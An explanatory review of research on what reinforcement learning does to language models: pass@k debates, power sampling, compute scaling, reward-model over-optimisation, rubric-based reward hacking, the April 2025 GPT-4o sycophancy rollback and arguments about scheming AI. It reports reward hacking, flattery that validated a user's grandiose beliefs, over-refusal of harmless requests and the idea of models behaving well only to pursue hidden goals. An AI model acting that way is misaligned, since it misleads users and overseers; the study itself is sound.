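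The team's causal test is less informative than it sounds. They let the base model write, replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, and recovered the trained model's accuracy exactly. Both models always chose their most probable token, so this procedure reproduces the trained model's own answer word for word. A better version still took its replacements from the trained model, but made them only where the base model was uncertain. It replaced between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens across the four pairs of models, and it matched the trained model on one pair and came close on another.

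The adapter experiment tested how much capacity the change needs. The team attached a rank-32 adapter to each base model and trained it to match the trained model's token probabilities on solutions to 100 problems. The adapters had under 0.5% of the models' parameters, yet they reproduced the trained models' accuracy on two maths benchmarks for all four pairs of base and trained models. This agrees with the earlier result in which 13 parameters were enough for a large gain. But a small adapter can hold either a new ability or a new preference, so its size doesn't show which one training produced.

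Akgül and colleagues then built a cheap substitute, ReasonMaxxer. It samples 20 solutions to each of 150 problems, keeps 50 that have both right and wrong solutions, and trains an adapter only at the tokens where the base model was uncertain. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average over six maths benchmarks from 35.1% to 47.2% for about $5. Two models trained with full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5% and cost an estimated $600 and $6,300.

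This method is in effect a policy gradient on one stored batch, though the paper calls it free of reinforcement learning. It weights each token's log-probability by the same normalised advantage as GRPO. Some of the comparisons look unreliable. One trained Qwen3 model scores 74.6% on MATH-500 but only 5% on the AMC 2023 competition, far below its starting model, which suggests a fault in the evaluation. Still, if 50 problems are enough for most of the gain on these benchmarks, much of what larger runs achieve there probably comes from selecting existing abilities.

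### Sampling harder from an untrained model

If training only selects, then a better way of sampling from the base model should match it without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tries this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows that training would end at this distribution if the reward were the base model's own log-probability, which requires no checker, and β were 1/(α − 1).

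Sampling from the power distribution differs from sharpening each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model opens a solution one way 60% of the time and then has six equally likely endings. The other 40% of the time, it opens differently and has only one ending. With α = 4, sharpening only the choice of opening picks the first opening 84% of the time. Sharpening the distribution over whole answers picks the second opening 98% of the time, because its single answer has a probability of 40% and each of the other six has only 10%. The power distribution therefore favours openings that lead to a single high-probability answer over those whose probability is spread across many answers.

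Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, so the sampler approximates it. It writes part of an answer, rewrites it from a random point, and keeps or rejects the new version depending on how probable the old and new versions are. *Reasoning with Sampling* reports single-answer accuracy on a par with reinforcement learning and sometimes better. *Power-SMC* (2026) gets similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by generating many candidate answers in parallel. It also finds that reinforcement-trained models stop benefiting from extra samples, while the sampled base model continues to improve. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, save computation by rewriting only near the points where the model is uncertain. Akgül and colleagues found that training changes these same points.

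Two papers from October 2026 are much less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran the original sampler on three base models. The sampler improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the trained models were still 8 to 12 points ahead. On AIME 2025, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.8% with the sampler and 13.3% when it always chose the most probable token. The paper describes its MATH-500 gains from sampling as consistent with the original result, so the disagreement probably comes mostly from the trained models in the comparison, because a weak training run is easy to match.

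*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) trained a model to produce the power distribution directly. This method approximated the distribution far better than earlier samplers, but it beat cautious token-by-token sampling only when the base model was already fairly well suited to the task. So on easier problems, sampling can replace some of what training does. On harder ones, the base model's most probable answer is often wrong, and choosing between right and wrong answers takes information that only the checker provides.

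### Evidence for new abilities

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. ProRL, an NVIDIA project, is usually cited as evidence that it does. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that ProRL ran for about 2,000 training steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, which took 16,000 GPU-hours for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. ProRL kept a KL penalty, periodically reset the policy and used measures to preserve variety. Its researchers report that the trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the starting model. NVIDIA later said this approach plateaued, and its successor, BroRL, samples many more answers per problem instead of only adding steps.

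Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) made the most careful attempt to reconcile these findings. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems and measured pass@k up to 1,024. Their most common result agreed with Yue and colleagues: pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%, so the model had learned something from the maths problems that it could use in planning.

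Whether coverage rose or fell also depended on the training data. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training reversed the change in pass@1024 on a coding benchmark. On AIME 2025, the same maths training raised coverage for one model and lowered it for the other.

Cheng and colleagues point out that wider coverage does not prove that the model has new strategies. Pass@1024 is most sensitive to problems that a model solves about once in 1,000 attempts. If training makes a rare but valid strategy ten times as common, a problem that the model solved once in 10,000 attempts rises from 10% to 64% on that measure. If training makes another strategy rarer, problems that need it no longer count as solved. Both effects can occur in the same run, which would explain why published results conflict. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) separately lists the problems that only the base model solves in 256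 samples and those that only the trained model solves, which shows gains and losses that an average would combine.

The same team also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 problems before and after training, with 16 answers to each problem from each version. The number of distinct approaches per problem fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the 16 base answers. Without a control, that figure isn't evidence of novelty, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 samples 44% of the time. A second batch of base answers would therefore also contain approaches missing from the first.

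In one of the team's examples, a coding problem about finding patterns in a text, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search. The base model used binary search on other problems, so training seems to have taught it to apply a familiar technique where it normally wouldn't.

A skill can be new even if the base model can already do each part of it. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so reinforcement learning on that problem alone would get almost no reward. The model solves a two-step problem once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If training on short problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the five-step problem 59% of the time. The base model would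 score about 1% on that problem at pass@1024, so by that measure the ability is new.

This arithmetic assumes that skill at a step carries over from short problems to long ones, and that doing steps in sequence is no harder than doing each one alone. Experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, which Akgül and colleagues cite, support a limited version of the idea. In their controlled setting, reinforcement learning produced real gains only on problems at the edge of what the model could already do.

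*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this to reply to Yue and colleagues. Ordinary training gets no signal from problems just outside the base model's range, because no sample solves them. The paper proposes adding a curriculum so that the model begins to earn rewards on those problems. On this view, the limit comes less from the policy gradient itself than from the choice of problems and the lack of directed exploration like AlphaGo Zero's.

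### Ceilings and speed

If the limit depends on how training is done, better recipes should reach higher. Khatri and colleagues tested this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on maths problems with a checker. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the average success rate on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling that R would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, R has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

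The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half closely.

Some choices raised the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between sampler and trainer, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with a difference of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO's or GSPO's also raised it by a large margin. Larger batches, a larger model and longer answers raised it too, although longer answers slowed progress at first. Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages and whether to run sampling and training continuously side by side, mostly changed the speed of progress.

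The two groups are less distinct than the paper's summary suggests. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, most versions approached about the same ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss, for example, mainly lowered B, from 2.01 to 1.77. A choice may raise the ceiling only when the rest of the recipe is fragile.

ScaleRL doesn't show whether training adds abilities, because it measures the average success rate and not the range of problems a model can solve. It does show that a plateau may result from the particular training recipe. Yue and colleagues got similar results from six algorithms in much smaller runs, and those results therefore can't establish how much reinforcement learning could improve the models they tested.

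Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, giving a straight line when compute is on a log scale. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Training on maths alone followed the straight line, while training on maths and code bent towards a plateau. The two rules are almost indistinguishable in the middle of an S-curve, so the straight-line gains in training scores that Meta reported for Muse Spark in April 2026 are compatible with a ceiling that the run had not yet approached.

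### The price of further gains

Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models to estimate how much compute further gains require. Giving o1 a hundred times more compute per answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half as many points. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this.

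He then estimates the compute needed for an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Others have estimated that achieving the same improvement by using more compute when the model answers would take about 1,000 times more. He doubles the number of zeros to get a 1,000,000-fold increase for reinforcement learning. Early increases were feasible because reinforcement learning started with very little compute. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

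The million-fold figure is the product of two rough conversion rates and should carry little weight. The slopes come from charts of one company's models, mostly tested on one competition, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the o1 chart's compute axis. The finding that accuracy grows with the logarithm of compute is much more reliable, since ScaleRL and Cheng and colleagues also report it in the middle of their curves.

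Ord links the poor scaling of reinforcement learning to the small amount of information in each reward. In a forum discussion, *how well does rl scale*, one reader objected that if reinforcement learning needs a constant factor more compute, the whole curve shifts along the logarithmic axis but keeps its slope. Low information explains a shallower slope only if that factor grows during training. This may well happen, as failures on the remaining problems become less informative, but it needs evidence.

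Another reader argued that reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, so a model without it might never match a model with it, even using 100 times the computation per answer. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes much longer reasoning useful, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, and considers this its main benefit. He also acknowledged that his closing remark, that developers may no longer be able to turn compute into intelligence, sounded stronger than he intended.

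When a model learns to use 30 times as many tokens well, neither definition neatly describes what it has gained. The habits involved, such as checking a result and trying again, already appear occasionally in base models. Selecting these habits can add an ability, because applying them consistently over a long answer lets the model solve problems that it never would in a short one.

### Frontier models and human feedback

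The most capable models of 2026 solve many problems that earlier models did not, but it is hard to tell from this how much reinforcement learning contributed. Their developers also changed the pretraining and the mid-training, a stage of further next-token training on selected material such as mathematics and code. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of these changes, and no developer appears to have published pass@k at large k for both a frontier model and its base model. Xiaomi's results for MiMo-V2.6-Pro do isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the score on long software tasks rose within a single reinforcement-learning run. But the score is a success rate, so the rise could reflect either selection or new ability.

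Almost all the evidence in this debate comes from training with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code, mostly using models with at most 32 billion parameters. Pass@k requires a way to check whether each answer is correct, which tasks such as writing a condolence letter don't have. The crossover that Yue and colleagues found therefore has no direct counterpart in training on human preferences. ScaleRL's ceilings may not apply there either, because a learned reward can continue to rise after the answers have stopped improving.

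The underlying mechanism does carry over to human feedback, since a policy gradient acts only on sampled answers, whatever the source of the reward. But a person can prefer the better of two failed answers, while a checker scores both zero. Human feedback can therefore move training in small steps towards behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way.

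## When the score rises and quality falls

Training on a learned reward can gradually lead a model to behaviour it never showed before, but every step also moves it further from the answers used to train the reward model on human preferences. The reward model is accurate only near those answers, so further away the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

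Suppose the answers in the comparisons run from 50 to 200 words, and people usually prefer the longer one because it covers more of what they asked. A reward model may learn to add a point for every extra 100 words, which is roughly right within that range. A policy trained on this score will write 600-word answers, which score four points more than the longest answers in the data even though nobody wants to read them.

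Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer measures what users want. The chapter reproduces a 2022 test in which Anthropic split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. At first, a policy trained against the first reward model also scored higher on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer raised its score on the second. The test cannot detect errors that both halves of the data share, such as a general preference for long answers.

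### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with real people would take a great many judgements at many points in training. To avoid that expense in the founding experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project.

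The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of those labels. The team then optimised a GPT-3-type policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. The scores are scaled so that the starting policy averages 0 and the gold score has a standard deviation of 1.

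The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how much optimisation helps, β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain, and each method has its own values of both. (The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small divergences.) The gold score peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β 0.25, best-of-n would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, with a gain of one standard deviation. The whole gain would be gone at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the gold score falls back to its starting level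 at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, compared with four times for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. In the reinforcement-learning formula, a single value of α fitted every proxy size and only β fell as the proxies grew, so a larger reward model mainly stayed reliable under more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times did not raise it.

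A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The team also tried a policy with 6 billion parameters, which had less to gain because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Each PPO step changes the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They conclude that KL divergence is a bad way to compare how hard two methods optimise,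 because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score.

Adding a KL penalty made the policy settle sooner but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, so its effect was similar to early stopping. The penalty also widened the gap between the scores, because it raised the proxy score at a given divergence. Lambert states that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. The experiment doesn't support him, although Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

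Why does the gold score fall, instead of just levelling off? Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then an answer with proxy score s has an expected gold score of

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

With equal variances, half of any rise in the proxy score is real, so the gold score would never fall. The team therefore attributes the fall mostly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data, like the 600-word answers in the example.

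The experiment leaves out a second problem, which is that people's labels can differ from what people actually want. The gold model's labels were correct by definition.

### Later measurements

Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that quality can start to fall before training completes one pass through the data.

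Gao's team found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, they prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

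where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Even if every comparison were relevant, 30,000 comparisons would support only 11 nats of useful optimisation. Ten times as many would add 2.3 nats and raise the largest possible gain from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations.

To test the rule, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gold score that best-of-n could reach. With noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A curve in log M fit nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The data therefore show steeply diminishing returns but don't establish the exact formula. The team tested best-of-n and an idealised reweighting of sampled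 answers, not PPO, so the figures in nats shouldn't be used as a limit for a PPO run.

The theory also predicts that the gold reward levels off instead of falling. Its proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The fall in real experiments must come from reward models that are worse than this estimate, for example because they give high scores to unfamiliar answers that a cautious estimate would score close to average.

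### When a small drift is enough

All these curves suggest that a policy close to its starting point is fairly safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely. They write the reward as true quality plus an error, and the outcome depends on how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

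$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence of the reference model. The proof constructs such a policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The resulting KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of a reward above t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

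For example, suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1.

| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 |

With a normally distributed reward, 0.15 nats would buy at most 0.55 standard deviations.

If the heavy tail comes from the error and true quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can hardly change average quality. The answers from such a policy are therefore about as good on average as the reference model's, even when the reward is arbitrarily high. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The nonsense sentence that scored 100,000, from the debate over filtering, is a small example of it.

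The same paper also proves that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. The team also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very poor return for that much divergence. The study covered a tiny fraction of possible texts and only two fairly small models, so other reward models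 may have heavier tails. A developer can also rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, as a right-or-wrong check already does.

Light tails don't explain why quality fell in Gao's experiment, since quality should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. In their example, the reward is right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for ordinary answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. When a developer keeps only answers that score above a very high threshold, nearly all of them are ordinary answers with large positive errors. However high the threshold, average quality never rises more than one standard deviation above the mean. Training on an unbiased reward model with light-tailed errors can therefore still favour ordinary answers over better ones.

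### Long answers and flattery

The most familiar symptom in chatbots is excessive length. Gao and colleagues mention that in other InstructGPT experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. The study of DPO-type methods found that penalising length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. When one error is closed off, training may simply exploit another. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on length. Lambert describes another symptom, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful.

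He is more careful about excessive refusals, such as when early chat models declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. People blamed "too much RLHF", but he points out that developers' guidelines for the training data set the balance between safety and helpfulness, so a model that refuses too often may have correctly learned what its labellers rewarded.

Flattery also starts with the labels. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), earlier analysis of human preference data found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. The paper also summarises a result that, to a first approximation, training makes agreement more common if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers.

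Strong optimisation can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty, even when the reward model captures that preference accurately. Suppose half of a model's answers initially agree with the user, and people prefer an agreeing answer 55% of the time when the two are otherwise equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward gap of 0.2. The best policy with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or 7.4, so 88% of its answers agree. With β at 0.05, 98% do.

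*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a correction aimed at this step. It picks the policy closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, subject to the rule that training must not increase agreement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this incredibly powerful.

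The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said the user ratings probably added to the flattery, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

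OpenAI has not published the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how a modest change in them could have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower on the primary reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. With weights of 80% and 20%, it scores 0.4 points lower overall, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, so training encourages flattery.

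The new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations the company required before a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

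The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are much the same kind of signal as the reward OpenAI had just added, so a model trained to earn users' approval would pass. Gao's experiment also leaves out this kind of failure, in which the ratings themselves depart from what is good for users. Collecting more ratings would only have given a more precise estimate of users' approval.

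OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also decided to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to invite volunteers to try a model first.

### What early stopping says about the optimiser

Part of the case for calling RLHF weak is that developers have to stop training on human preferences early. The evidence here suggests that the reward is the cause. In Gao's experiment, the proxy score was still rising when the gold score began to fall, so PPO could still optimise the reward it was given. With a larger reward model, the same algorithm could optimise further before the gold score peaked.

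DeepSeek likewise ran GRPO far longer on rule-based rewards than on preference rewards, which the model learned to exploit. Frontier models exploit flaws in checkers too, but a good checker stays useful far longer than a reward model.

These results don't show that PPO is a strong optimiser in general, because even a weak optimiser can overoptimise a reward model with only 3 million parameters. When training is stopped early, we also can't tell how much further PPO could have gone with a better reward.

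### Larger, combined and fresher reward models

If the reward sets the limit, a better reward should move it. Larger reward models and more comparisons do, as Gao's results show, but with diminishing returns. Another approach is to collect fresh comparisons as training proceeds, so that the reward model learns about the answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by

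$$\beta\, d \log k$$

The second round adds 0.69 βd, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of PPO on a policy with 410 million parameters. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had diverged by about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains flattened after three rounds, much as the logarithm predicts, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method they tried.

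Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, and was clearly better than using only the latest batch. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each time also helped. Policies that continued from the previous round had often over-optimised already, and were hard to recover even with a better reward model. Gao's formula assumes short rounds, whereas Wolf's were long enough for each policy to go past its peak, so these results don't refute the formula.

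Combining reward models gave mixed results. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores of all the models trained so far did no better than using the newest one alone. With the 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both helped much more, and did nearly as well as pooling all the data. All these models are tiny by current standards. An ensemble can correct only errors on which its members disagree, so it would not correct a preference for flattery that all labellers share.

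### Rubrics

Many developers now score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have a language model check each criterion. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues for rubrics on the ground that how well training works depends on the reward's accuracy among the very best answers. This fits the formula for the best policy. At a low β, that policy puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, so errors among mediocre ones hardly matter.

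Rubrics don't prevent over-optimisation. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics reached a peak gold score of 31.2% on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of health questions, around step 240. Its gold score then declined while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. A model trained on science rubrics lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Rubric scores have an upper limit, so capping the reward doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, even though it rules out the catastrophic kind.

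*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking, one of which is a checker that misapplies the rubric. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models judged the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the team measured the share of the training checker's newly credited criteria that all three judges rejected.

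| Checker | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak checker gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required statement without making it, or mentioned the right topic without making the right point. The strong checker made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

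The other cause is the rubric. After medical training with the strong checker, three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, so the model learned to write long answers with more claims, including more false ones.

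The judges in this study were all language models, and the team trained each configuration only once. Such judges often rate longer answers higher, but that bias would have favoured the trained model, so it can't explain the result.

The same study offers a way to decide when to stop training that takes little compute. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the study measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns the criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' rubric score. The training reward peaked at or near the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Because the gap follows the rubric score, it doesn't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

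## What the strength of current methods implies for safety

Some people take comfort from the idea that current training is gentle. Their argument has three premises:

- Current training puts limited pressure on a model to earn reward.
- Under limited pressure, a model still behaves much like the human text it learned from, so it is unlikely to exploit the reward in extreme ways.
- Future training will be similar.

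In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) comes close to this position. He finds it implausible that developers could keep scaling up networks, apply pretraining and "light RLHF", and end up with a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own goals later. He is disputing a well-known argument for expecting schemers, not claiming that making AI safe is easy.

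That argument counts possible AIs. Few goals would make an AI behave well sincerely, but an AI with almost any long-term goal could scheme, behaving well only as a means to an end. Since possible schemers outnumber sincere AIs, the argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer. Turner, quoting an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, answers that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Of the functions that fit a sample of four-digit sums, vastly more fail on other sums than get them right. A network trained on the sample can still learn to add, because training does not pick functions at random.

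This is a good objection to counting functions. It removes one reason to expect scheming, but as Turner acknowledges, it doesn't show that scheming is impossible, so separate evidence is needed for the reassuring argument.

### How much pressure training applies

The pressure from human feedback does seem limited. Paul Christiano, who led early RLHF work at OpenAI, believes people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour in practice, compared with the training developers would otherwise have used. In the comments on Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he calls the difference between GPT-3 tuned with supervised learning and GPT-3 tuned with RLHF real but modest. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect on the world if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues alone.

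The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a rough comparison of the stages of training in *Foom & Doom 2*. He imagines asking a model for a difficult proof and guesses its chance of success after each stage. The last column converts his guesses into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
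| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| Verifiable rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

Byrnes credits pretraining with 99% of a current model's competence. His figures give 95%, but he says they are made up, so the difference hardly matters. He concludes that later training mostly favours some pretrained patterns of behaviour over others, which agrees with much of the evidence on pass@k.

This way of counting is a poor guide to danger, though, for the same reason that a small KL divergence is. In the example, the two reinforcement-learning stages together make success 300 times as likely, and the same increase would take a form of cheating from one answer in 300 to every answer.

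Optimisation pressure is also harder to call limited when the reward comes from a checker, because developers can then train for much longer and often drop the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Whether a lightly trained model stays close to human text

A critic in the 2022 debate over filtering argued that optimisation breaks the link between what raters like and what is true. Raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive but invented explanation to "I don't know". In ordinary text, arguments that look well reasoned tend to be consistent with themselves and with other sources, and a pretrained model preserves some of that connection. Reinforcement learning then directly rewards the appearance of good reasoning, so the model can learn to produce that appearance without the consistency.

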